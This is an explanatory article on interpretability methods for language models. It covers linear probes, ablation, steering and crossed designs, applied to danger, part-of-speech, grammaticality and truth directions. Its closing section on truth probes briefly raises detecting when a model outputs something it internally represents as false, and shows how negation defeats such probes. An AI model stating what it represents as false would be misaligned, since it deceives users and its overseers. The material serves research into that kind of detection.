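# Whether interpretability probes can establish the grain and generality of a language model's internal categories

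## Grain, generality and the three kinds of test

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text by turning the text into long lists of numbers and transforming those lists many times. Interpretability research studies how the numbers relate to the text. One of its standard tools is the probe, a small classifier that researchers fit to the numbers to read off a property, such as whether a statement is true or whether an action is morally wrong. Probes often sort test items almost perfectly, but researchers disagree about what this means, because a probe may have picked up either the labeled property or some other property that those items happen to share.

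Suppose a researcher writes a hundred prompts in which a user reports taking a dangerous dose of a drug, and a hundred in which the dose is safe. Some pattern in the model's activations separates the two sets, and the researcher names it "danger". But the dangerous prompts also contain larger numbers, describe something more unpleasant, and may use more medical language ("overdose", "liver"). A pattern that responded to any of these differences would also separate the two sets.

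Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* describes a real case of this kind. Researchers varied the amount of Tylenol (paracetamol) that a user claimed to have taken and kept the rest of the message the same. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, a pattern they had labelled "afraid" grew stronger in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and one labelled "calm" grew weaker. Changing only the dose rules out differences of topic and vocabulary as explanations, but not number size, because danger and number rise together in that series. A series in which a larger number meant less danger would separate the two. Number size is a serious alternative explanation because Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, found it strongly encoded in all 17 models they examined. In each model, the activity of the best number-tuned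 neuron (a single unit of the network) correlated with the number at between 0.68 and 0.98 on held-out inputs.

### Grain and generality

An internal category is any distinction among inputs that a model draws in its internal activity, whatever name researchers give it. The *grain* of a category is how fine the distinction is, meaning which differences between inputs it captures and which it leaves out. If the pattern in the example responds to every unpleasant prompt, dangerous or not, its grain is coarser than "danger". In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) describe an older, philosophical form of this problem, which asks what makes a representation stand for cats rather than cat-shaped things.

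The *generality* of a category is the range of topics, wordings, formats, languages and tasks in which the model uses that same category. A model would use a broadly general danger category when a user reports a gas leak, when the message is in Portuguese, and when the model is writing a story instead of giving advice.

Grain and generality are separate questions. A model might distinguish a lethal dose of paracetamol from a merely excessive one, but only in English questions that state the dose in milligrams. That category is fine-grained but local. Another model might respond to overdoses, gas leaks, insults and failed exams in any language with the same pattern, which amounts to "something bad here" and is coarse but very general. Wide reach is therefore no evidence of fine grain. If anything, a coarse category should generalize more easily, because more things fall under it.

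### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a mid-sized model. Each layer updates every token's list using information from the tokens before that one, so the list for the word "grams" can carry information about the number in front of it and the drug named a sentence earlier. The model then uses the last token's final list to compute a probability for every possible next token.

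The list of numbers for one token at one layer is an *activation*. It usually holds thousands of numbers, so it is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A *direction* is a line in that space, and researchers read an input's position along the line as the degree to which the input has some property. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models store properties this way. It does not hold for everything. Models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for instance. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that a claim about a direction is well defined only once the researcher has fixed the model, the place in the network, the definition of the property and the dataset. A researcher who describes a "danger direction" therefore needs to specify the layer, the token and the set of prompts.

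### Reading a label off the activations

A *linear probe* for a yes-or-no label has the form

p = σ(w·h + b)

h is the activation, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results, b shifts the total, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts it to a probability p. The researcher leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts w and b until p is high for dangerous prompts and low for safe ones, then scores the probe on new prompts.

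A *difference-in-means direction* needs no fitting. The researcher averages the activations over the dangerous prompts, averages them over the safe ones, and subtracts:

v = mean(h, dangerous) − mean(h, safe)

This vector contains everything that differs on average between the two sets, wanted or not.

Researchers often score either method by *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 the safe prompts tend to score higher.

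A high score shows that a simple readout can recover the label from the activations. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports probes for 164 distinctions on a single layer. In the trained model the median accuracy was about 0.999 and the lowest was 0.902; before training the median was 0.653. Since nearly every distinction gets a high score in the trained model, the score cannot tell them apart. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) points out that some of the success may also come from the probe itself or from information already in the input. A common safeguard is the control task, in which researchers fit a second probe to random labels. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) subtract the second probe's score from the real one, which discounts whatever a probe can achieve by memorising a label for each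 word.

A probe's failure is even weaker evidence than its success, because a poor score shows only that the label is not linearly readable at the chosen place. *Excess Separability* (2026) therefore treats negative results as weak evidence of absence. A probe may also do poorly because the model makes the distinction differently from the label. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a disc was black or white scored 62 to 75%. When researchers changed the label to whether the disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, probes of the same kind reached 99%.

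### Changing the activations

*Ablation* removes a direction while the model runs. For an activation x and a direction v of length 1, the new activation is

x′ = x − (x·v)v

The term x·v is the position of x along the direction, and subtracting that much of v sets the position to zero. In two dimensions, with x = (5, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the position is 3 and the new activation is (3.2, −2.4), whose position along v is 0. The part of x at right angles to v doesn't change. The model then continues its computation from the new activation. If its warnings about overdoses disappear, the direction was contributing to them. *Erasure* goes further and removes every direction from which a linear classifier could recover the label.

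*Steering* adds a direction instead. Wu and colleagues use the form

h′ = h + c‖h‖v

where v again has length 1, ‖h‖ is the typical length of an activation at that layer and c is a chosen strength. Scaling by ‖h‖ matters because activations are longer in some models than in others, so that a fixed push which is strong in one is feeble in the next. The details of the push can decide the outcome. Wu and colleagues counted a concept as steerable only if its direction made words for the concept more likely than words for a rival (Paris over Tokyo, say), the rival's direction did the reverse, and random directions did neither. At a layer and strength they had fixed by hand, between 25% and 88% of concepts passed, depending on the size of the model. When they chose the layer and strength on a separate set of concepts, between 71% and 100% did.

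An intervention can show that changing the direction changes behaviour, which no probe can show. A probe can read information that the model barely uses. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe could often recover a word's broader category from Qwen3 14B, although the same directions barely controlled the words the model produced. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) analysed a true/false probe with a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned patterns) and found that the patterns that best matched the probe's weights were often not the ones that changed the model's answers. Patterns chosen partly by how strongly they were active flipped the behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as those that best matched the weights.

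Even a successful intervention does not establish what the direction represents. Suppose the direction in the dose example tracks unpleasantness rather than danger. Adding it would probably still make the model's responses about a dose more alarmed, and removing it would make them calmer, just as with a direction for danger. Williams and colleagues cite the philosopher Harding's argument that one erasure method, iterative null space projection, cannot distinguish the content a researcher has in mind from content confounded with it. Interventions also affect properties they were not meant to change. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and subject area. Although their probe for each property did well on that property and no better than chance on the others, steering the sparse-autoencoder pattern that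 best matched one property often shifted several.

### Asking for ratings and choices

A behavioural test examines the model's answers without reading or changing its activations. The researcher asks the model to rate the danger of each dose, or to say which of two doses is worse, and checks which differences in the inputs change the answers. If the model rates ten grams of paracetamol far above half a gram, that distinction has reached the output. If it gives the same rating to a lethal dose and a merely excessive one, either the model never represented the distinction or the distinction didn't reach the output.

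Such a test does not show which internal mechanism produced the ratings. Many could, including a memorised table of drug limits unrelated to the direction the probe found. Williams and colleagues nevertheless object to ranking behavioural work below work on internals. They argue that edge cases and patterns of breakdown constrain what the mechanism can be. If a model rated 500 milligrams as more dangerous than 10 grams, for example, that would show that it relies on the numeral, and the researcher would know where to look next.

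The three tests are most informative when applied to the same direction. In *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026), probing finds a candidate direction, a behavioural benchmark measures the model's answers, and steering checks whether the direction drives those answers. If the probe is accurate but steering has little effect, this counts as a sign that the probe has found a quirk of the dataset. Even if all three results agree, the category's grain remains uncertain when every prompt in the study comes from the same confounded set.

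### Crossing the factors

Researchers can remove the confound in a test of grain by varying the coarse and fine properties one at a time while holding the other fixed. Number size is easy to separate from danger with paracetamol doses, because changing the unit changes the numeral but not the dose. For example, 10 grams is as dangerous as 10,000 milligrams, and half a gram is as safe as 500 milligrams.

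A hypothetical probe has learned to output "dangerous" whenever the number in a prompt is large. The table shows two sets of 200 prompts each, and all the counts are invented.

| | Large numeral (probe answers "dangerous") | Small numeral (probe answers "safe") |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous dose | Confounded set: 95. Crossed set: 50. All correct | Confounded set: 5. Crossed set: 50. All wrong |
| Safe dose | Confounded set: 5. Crossed set: 50. All wrong | Confounded set: 95. Crossed set: 50. All correct |

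The probe gets 190 of 200 prompts right (95%) in the confounded set, but only 100 of 200 (50%) in the crossed set, which is no better than chance. This shows that the probe does not detect danger, but it does not settle whether the model represents danger. The activations may well encode it too, and a new probe trained on the crossed prompts could find it.

Real probes tend to mix the two properties, and AUROC can fail to reveal the mixture even on crossed data. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows this by comparing two scores, T and T + αN, where T is 1 if the property of interest is present and 0 otherwise, N is defined the same way for the confound, and α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the second score is 1.5 for a dangerous dose with a large numeral, 1 for a dangerous dose with a small one, 0.5 for a safe dose with a large one and 0 for a safe dose with a small one.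 Both scores have an AUROC of 1 because they rank every dangerous prompt above every safe one, even though the second score also changes when only the numeral changes.

Klein measured this in an experiment that trained probes to detect whether a restaurant review praises the service, using reviews in which praise for service and praise for food agreed 90% of the time. On Qwen2.5-7B, nine probes had AUROCs statistically indistinguishable from the best. Rewriting only what a review said about the food moved their service scores by 54 to 83% of the gap between good-service and bad-service reviews. For probes that distinguish surgeons from nurses, changing only the person's gender moved scores by 9 to 42% of the corresponding gap. The service probes with near-top AUROC all responded fully to edits of the service, so the half of the crossed design that edits only the service would have passed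 them all.

The probes did worst on toxicity. In the comments used to fit them, toxicity usually coincided with a mention of Muslims or LGBTQ people. More often than not, even the most accurate probes then rated harmless comments about those groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither, so their AUROC on these conflicting cases was below 0.5.

Most of the error came from the data used for fitting. When Klein balanced the two properties in that data, the systematic shift nearly vanished for gender and shrank for food. Some of it remained for food because the model's directions for good food and good service are similar, so a difference in means for one picks up a little of the other. Balancing also works only for confounds that someone has thought of. The dose example has three (number size, medical language and unpleasantness), and crossing all three with danger requires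 sixteen kinds of prompt, including a few odd ones, such as a user cheerfully reporting a lethal dose.

Klein's edits show which features of the text a score tracks, but Klein acknowledges that they do not show what the model computes with it. The same crossed design can be used for the other tests. A researcher can ablate the supposed danger direction, then ask the model which of two doses is more dangerous and which of two numbers is larger. If the direction does represent danger, ablating it should hurt only the answers about danger.

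### Fitting in one context and testing in another

To test generality, the researcher fits the probe in one context and tests it in another without refitting, for example fitting it on drug doses and testing it on gas leaks. Neuroscientists have long used this design on brain recordings, and Kaplan, Man and Greening (2015), in *Multivariate cross-classification*, review it as a way to find neural patterns that abstract across contexts. In a geometric version, the researcher computes the difference in means separately in each context and checks whether the two vectors line up. If they do, one readout can serve both contexts, as *Testing the generalization of neural representations* explains.

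Soto and Narasiwodeyar (2023), in *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests*, point out that above-chance transfer shows only that a code does not change completely with context, not that it ignores context altogether. They recommend a companion test of whether performance drops between the old context and the new. Transfer with no detectable drop makes a context-tolerant code likely, and a drop with no transfer makes a context-bound one likely. If both tests are positive, or neither is, the result is inconclusive. When they tried this on human visual cortex, where earlier work had established that the coding of position and orientation depends on context, the transfer test alone wrongly suggested that it did not. Part of that error comes from brain scanners, which blur many neurons into one reading. Researchers on language models have the exact activations, but a probe reduces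 these to a single number, so two rather different codes can still look alike.

Transfer scores can also fall below chance, which is 0.5. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* describes a classifier that learned to tell left from right for a person's own position on a screen. It scored 0.73 when applied to the position of prey the person was chasing, and 0.32 when applied to prey the person had passed over. The second score was too far below chance to be luck. The same axis was in use with its sign reversed, so the two representations were connected despite the low score.

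Transfer to a new context does not establish a category's grain. A probe that transfers from overdoses to gas leaks may be detecting danger, or it may be detecting unpleasantness, which gas leaks also have. It could also be detecting number size, even if the new prompts spell out their numbers. Wu and colleagues found number-tuned neurons in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models that kept much of their response when "17" became "seventeen". To establish both grain and generality, the researcher has to vary danger, unpleasantness and number size independently in the new context as well.

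### The same question about pigeons

Animal behaviour researchers met this problem decades earlier, when they asked whether an animal that had learned to tell two sets of pictures apart had acquired a concept. Pusch, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain*, trace the work back to Herrnstein and Loveland, who rewarded pigeons for pecking at photographs with people in them. The birds then sorted photographs they had never seen. Pusch and colleagues treat that step as the hallmark of category learning, because a bird can simply memorise the training pictures. Pigeons can even learn groupings chosen at random, though far more slowly.

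Success on new items did not settle whether pigeons had grasped sameness. In a matching task, a pigeon sees a colour on a middle key and earns food by pecking the side key that shows the same colour. Birds that had learned this with red and green did fairly well when the colours changed to yellow and blue. But *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* points out that pigeons tend to treat yellow as similar to red and blue as similar to green, so a bird could succeed by responding to the new colours as it had to the old ones. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* finds better evidence in birds that trained on shapes and then transferred to colours, where no such resemblance can help. *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* does not accept that evidence either, because pigeons learn red-green matching very quickly anyway.

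The word "concept" implied less in these disputes than it does elsewhere. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, animal researchers who use it are often asking whether an animal's responses generalise at the level of a category. Psychologists and philosophers usually require more, such as the thinker's ability to recombine the concept freely with others.

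## Grammatical categories

Researchers developed many of the standards for probing by studying grammar, where linguists had already labelled large collections of text. The Penn Treebank, which includes many *Wall Street Journal* articles, gives each word one of about 45 part-of-speech tags. These fine-grained tags separate singular nouns from plural ones and past-tense verbs from gerunds. Merging them into nouns, verbs, adjectives and so on gives about a dozen coarse tags, so researchers can compare a model's categories with either set.

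### Random labels for words

By 2019, probes could predict part of speech with about 97% accuracy, but nobody knew how much of that accuracy came from the probe's own training. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that recognises "the" and has memorised its tag will label it correctly even if the model has no category of determiners.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect by giving every distinct word a random tag, which it kept in every sentence. "Cat" might always count as a verb and "ran" as a determiner. A language model can't have learned these labels from text, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's *selectivity* as

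selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random tags

They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. On its first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, although the larger one could also memorise most of the random tags. Cutting the larger probe's hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points.

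The larger probe also often mistagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", which the linear probe did much less. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe combined separate signs that a word was plural and that it was a name. If so, the model supplied only these two coarser distinctions, and the probe built the finer category from them.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Even on an untrained network on top of ELMo's basic word vectors, the probe reached 96.3% accuracy, with a selectivity of 20.6. The first layer may therefore have its small lead because a probe can identify individual words more easily there.

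*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's label. Selectivity therefore corrects for little besides this memorisation. A probe that responded to any word following "the" could be highly selective without detecting nouns.

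### Removing part of speech

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses the properties that probes can detect. They studied BERT, a model that learns to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. To remove part of speech, they fitted a linear classifier to BERT's final activations and deleted the directions it used. They repeated this on what was left until no classifier did meaningfully better than guessing the most common tag. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

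In the main experiment, BERT could see the words it had to predict, so its accuracy started at 94%. All figures below are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removing the property | Word prediction after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (subject, object and so on) | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
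| Type of named entity (person, place and so on) | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property damaged BERT's predictions. The rank correlation was about 0.09 in size (p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a real correlation. Even so, removing phrase boundaries did no harm, although probes found them with 83 to 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing. BERT may have finished using this information by the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words to be predicted and removed phrase boundaries from the middle layers instead, predictions got slightly worse.

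However, removing the fine tags meant deleting 585 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting that many at random was already very destructive. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment and found that random deletion did more damage, lowering accuracy to 4.9%, compared with 14.6% for deleting the fine tags. The drop from deleting the tags was therefore not evidence that BERT used part of speech.

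Dobrzeniecka and colleagues tried two methods that were more precise. Mean projection removes one difference-in-means direction for each tag, so 45 tags require only 45 directions. The other method, from *LEACE* (2023), provably prevents any linear classifier from recovering the label. With these methods, removing the fine tags lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to between 65 and 71%, and removing the coarse tags lowered it to between 87 and 90%. Random deletions of the same size lowered it by less than half a percentage point.

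This is better evidence that BERT uses part of speech, and the larger loss for fine tags suggests that it uses distinctions finer than noun versus verb. Some of the extra loss may have another cause, because a few fine tags cover only one word. "To", for example, has its own tag, so removing that tag also removes information about which word it is.

In Elazar and colleagues' experiment with hidden words, removing coarse part-of-speech information from BERT reduced accuracy much more on determiners (from 82 to 17%) than on nouns (from 43 to 34%). English has few determiners, so knowing that a hidden word is a determiner narrows the choice much more than knowing that it is a noun. After the removal, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final".

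The layer where a property is easiest to read may not be the layer where it matters most. *LEACE* reports that removing part-of-speech information from BERT had its main effect at layer 11, whereas probes work best at earlier layers.

### Coarse and fine tags

A probe looks for categories that the researcher has chosen. In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) instead grouped activations by similarity, then checked whether the groups matched grammatical tags. They took 25,000 distinct words in up to ten contexts each and sorted the activations at each layer of seven models into 1,000 clusters. A cluster matched a tag if at least 90% of its words had that tag.

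Few clusters matched the fine part-of-speech tags, with 13% doing so in one version of BERT and 26% in a multilingual version. When Sajjad and colleagues merged the 48 tags into 27, mainly by combining the different kinds of noun, verb and adjective, these shares rose to 42% and 53%. The share at least doubled in six of the seven models and rose from 24% to 47% in the other. Merging 73 tags for types of meaning into 15 had a similar but smaller effect, raising the share from 7% to 15% in the first version of BERT and from 16% to 26% in the multilingual one.

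Sajjad and colleagues conclude that models often learn the coarse hierarchy without following the fine categories. But part of the increase in matches is automatic, because merging tags can never turn a match into a mismatch and makes the 90% threshold easier to reach. Merging the same number of tags at random would show how much of the increase depends on grammar.

The clusters are more informative than the percentages. One contained past, present and "-ing" forms of verbs with similar meanings. It was coarser than the fine tags, because it mixed tenses, but finer than "verb", because it included only some kinds of action. This is consistent with the high accuracy of probes for fine tags, because clustering mainly reflects the largest differences in the activations, while a probe can detect a small difference even when others are larger.

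### Probes for grammaticality

Researchers have recently turned from single words to whole sentences. A sentence is grammatical if it follows the rules of its language, even if people are very unlikely to say it. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but people often make this mistake. A long grammatical sentence with an unusual meaning may be much less probable than this one.

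Language models learn by predicting text, so any test of whether they represent grammaticality could be measuring probability instead. Some linguists have argued that such models cannot separate grammaticality from probability. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this claim on six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

The researchers fitted their probe without human judgments of grammaticality. They took 50,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank and from books, and damaged a copy of each by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words or shuffling five neighbouring words. They then trained a linear probe to distinguish the originals from the damaged copies using the activation at the last token. When they asked the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to judge a sample, it accepted 94% of the originals and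 6% of the damaged copies.

For comparison, Wang, Qiu and colleagues scored each sentence by the average log-probability of its T tokens:

score = (1/T) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

The main test was BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of sentence pairs that differ slightly, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". When each sentence got its own score, the probe's AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.79, depending on the model, compared with 0.58 to 0.62 for probability. The probe also did better on CoLA, a collection of separate acceptable and unacceptable sentences, with about 0.75 to 0.82 compared with 0.63 to 0.69.

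The gap was smaller when the task was to pick the grammatical sentence in a BLiMP pair. The probe was right 80 to 88% of the time, and probability was right 75 to 80% of the time. Pairing helps because two nearly identical sentences share most of the other features that affect probability, such as topic. Probability beat the probe on some constructions, and it did so in all six models on pairs that tested ellipsis (leaving out words that the listener can supply).

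These results are good evidence of generality, because the probe learned from crudely damaged sentences and still detected subtle errors. But crude damage also tends to make a sentence nonsensical, so the probe might have learned to detect anything odd. Wang, Qiu and colleagues checked this with pairs in which both sentences were grammatical but one was less plausible, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The probe should separate these sentences only if it detects oddness in general rather than grammatical errors.

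On the plausibility pairs, the probe did substantially worse than probability, although it had done better on grammar. Because the same probe had succeeded on subtle grammatical errors, its low score on plausibility suggests that its category is narrower than "odd sentence", rather than that the probe is poor. The probe may still be somewhat sensitive to plausibility, since it was compared with probability and not with chance.

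The probe's scores also correlated only weakly to moderately with sentence probability (0.09 to 0.47 across models and test sets). Adding each sentence's probability as an input did not consistently improve the probe.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues then applied the English probe to other languages without refitting it. The table gives AUROCs for the strongest and weakest of the four models they tested.

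| Language | Gemma 2 9B: probe | Gemma 2 9B: probability | Llama 3.2 1B: probe | Llama 3.2 1B: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Dutch | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Russian | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Japanese | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Chinese | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The probe clearly transfers to every language in Gemma 2 9B, most strongly to Swedish, which is closely related to English. In Llama 3.2 1B, it transfers little except to Swedish. Probability did better than the probe at choosing between paired Dutch sentences in all four models, an exception to the probe's lead.

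Probes fitted to other languages transferred less well, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.60. Wang, Qiu and colleagues suggest that English dominates the models' internal representations because it dominates their training text. But the comparison is unfair because they ran it only on Llama 3.2 1B, where the English probe was also weak, and fitted the other probes to existing collections of judgments in each language instead of the 50,000 sentences and damaged copies used for English.

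### Transfer between grammatical phenomena

Random damage to sentences produces many kinds of error at once, so a probe that detects them well could be relying on one general category or a mixture of local ones. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, separated these possibilities by fitting a probe to one grammatical phenomenon and testing it on another. For instance, they tested a probe fitted to subject-verb agreement errors on errors with words such as "ever" and "any", which usually need a negative context.

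Li and Kim used difference-in-means directions from the last layer of 25 models, ranging from 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Forty of the BLiMP sets mark the critical word, the point at which the sentence can no longer be completed grammatically. Li and Kim fitted a probe on each of these sets and tested it on all forty, which gave 1,600 combinations per model. They ran every combination at the critical word, at the final punctuation mark and, as a control, at the token just before the critical word. The probes detected nothing at the control position, where no error has occurred yet.

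Probes were more accurate on the phenomenon they had been fitted to than on others. The gap averaged 14.0% at the critical word, where the error occurs (6 to 18% depending on the model), and 6.6% at the end of the sentence (2 to 11%). The category is therefore partly specific to each phenomenon, especially at the critical word. By the end of the sentence, the models' activations seem to reflect more of what different errors have in common.

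Li and Kim counted a probe as successful if its accuracy was significantly higher, and at least five points higher, than that of probes fitted to shuffled labels. For probes at the end of the sentence, 94% of combinations succeeded in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 8% did in the smallest model. Leaving out the same-phenomenon combinations lowered the average success rate by only 2.2 points. Transfer between phenomena is common in large models by this measure, but five points is a lenient threshold. In the five models with the clearest signal, successful probes averaged 67% accuracy on English, where guessing gives 50%.

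Sets of sentences about different phenomena might still share surface features, so Li and Kim measured how similar the sets were in sentence length, vocabulary and average activations. Transfer was better between similar sets, but even after a regression removed these effects, accuracy stayed well above accuracy with shuffled labels.

The researchers tested whether the probes were tracking probability instead of grammar. Grammatical sentences are usually more probable than ungrammatical ones, so the researchers reversed this relationship in the fitting data by using the least probable fifth of grammatical sentences and the most probable fifth of ungrammatical ones. A probe that tracked probability would have learned to classify improbable sentences as grammatical. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.

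They tested plausibility with a crossed design. Probes fitted to plausible sentences had to detect grammatical errors in sentences that were all implausible, where a detector of general oddness should fail. Accuracy fell by about one point on average, and 90% of the successful probes remained successful. This is stronger evidence of grain than a low score on plausibility, because it shows that the probes still detect errors when plausibility doesn't distinguish the sentences.

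Grammar probes also succeeded in 11% of tests on non-grammatical properties such as plausibility, truth and how easily a reader can picture the sentence, compared with 56% of tests on other grammatical phenomena. To test whether overlap with these properties explained the probes' success, Li and Kim removed the properties' directions from the grammar direction, just as ablation removes a direction from an activation.

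Removing the average direction for other grammatical phenomena left the probes unable to detect errors, while removing the average of the non-grammatical directions made almost no difference. The grammar probes therefore rely heavily on a shared component that is largely separate from the other properties tested. Those properties do not cover every possible confound. For example, moral content can sway models' grammaticality ratings.

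Li and Kim also tested English probes on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin in five models. Compared with probes fitted in the test language, the English probes had only slightly lower success rates in the Llama models, but much lower rates in OLMo 7B and Qwen3 4B. A category that is general across English constructions may still be specific to English.

### Whether models use the direction

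None of these results shows that a model uses its grammaticality direction. Wang, Qiu and colleagues read activations without changing them. Li and Kim removed directions only from the probe, and they leave causal tests to future work. Wang, Qiu and colleagues also asked the models whether sentences were acceptable, with a few examples in the prompt. The answers were less accurate than the probe for every model and test set.

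Wang, Mallinar and colleagues give another reason for caution. They followed Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints from throughout training. In the 410-million-parameter model, the selectivity of a probe for whether the next verb would be singular or plural rose fastest at around step 300, while the model's accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose fastest at around step 1,400. The probe could therefore read the information well before the model made good use of it.

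Probes can also read a property after the model's behaviour has stopped matching it. The same model's predictions came closest to plain word frequencies at step 256, then moved away from them as the model learned to use context. Probes could read word frequency just as well for the rest of training.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues also measured whether changes along a probe's directions would affect the model's prediction error. They computed the gradient, which gives the change in an activation that would alter the error fastest, and found the fraction π of its squared length that lay within the probe's k directions. In a space of d dimensions, k random directions would capture k/d on average, so their score was

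log₂(π / (k/d))

If 10 directions out of 1,000 capture 4% of the gradient instead of the expected 1%, the score is 2. The paper then subtracts the score of a probe fitted to random labels, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task. For part of speech, the result was positive at every layer and every checkpoint from step 64 onwards, so prediction error was especially sensitive to those directions. The paper warns against taking this as evidence that the model uses part of speech, because the measure describes the gradient, not what the model relies on.

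In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) looked for detectors of grammatical errors among latents, the patterns that sparse autoencoders had learned from six models. For each of 13 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, they intervened by choosing the latents that were more active on ungrammatical sentences and setting them to zero.

Removing a true error detector was expected to have three effects: the ungrammatical sentence would become more probable, the grammatical one would barely change, and the ungrammatical one would gain more probability than the grammatical one. The first effect was common, appearing for 6 to 13 phenomena per model, but all three rarely occurred together. One phenomenon met all three conditions with statistical significance, and only in GPT-2, the oldest model tested. No latent worked as a detector across all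 the phenomena.

Removing the latents chosen for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and that of grammatical sentences by 0.23. These latents apparently affected the probability the model assigned to sentences in general.

This result does not rule out that the models use a general grammaticality category. Hardy and Padó note that their selection score may have missed the right latents, that the autoencoder may have merged error detection into other latents, or that the mechanism may be spread over several layers. The probing results make the last possibility more likely, since Wang, Qiu and colleagues could detect grammaticality using small random sets of neurons from all layers. Hardy and Padó also removed autoencoder latents rather than the directions that the probes had found. A direct test would be to ablate Li and Kim's shared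 direction and check whether the model loses its preference for grammatical sentences but keeps its preference for plausible ones.

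## Truth and falsehood

Researchers have also looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones, partly because it could reveal when a model outputs something it internally represents as false. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested an early kind of truth probe on sentences containing "not". The probes labelled 81 to 83% of scientific facts correctly, but only 37 to 41% of negated ones, worse than guessing. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) found that truth probes can transfer widely in larger models if the fitting data includes statements and their opposites. For example, probes fitted to comparisons between numbers were over 95% accurate on translations of Spanish words. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explained both results with two directions, one that separates true from false in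 every sentence and one that reverses when a sentence contains "not".

### Sentences with "not"

A probe fitted only to affirmative sentences could learn the rule "true" or the rule "true if affirmative, false if negated". In the table, a plus sign means the rule gives a positive answer.

| Sentence | "True" | "True if affirmative, false if negated" |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | + | + |
| Paris is in Australia | − | − |
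| Paris is not in Australia | + | − |
| Paris is not in France | − | + |

The rules agree on every affirmative sentence and disagree on every negated one, so affirmative data cannot distinguish them, however many topics it covers. The right-hand rule can also be described more simply as being positive whenever the city and the country belong together. Marks and Tegmark suggest that models may represent "close association" of this kind as well as truth.

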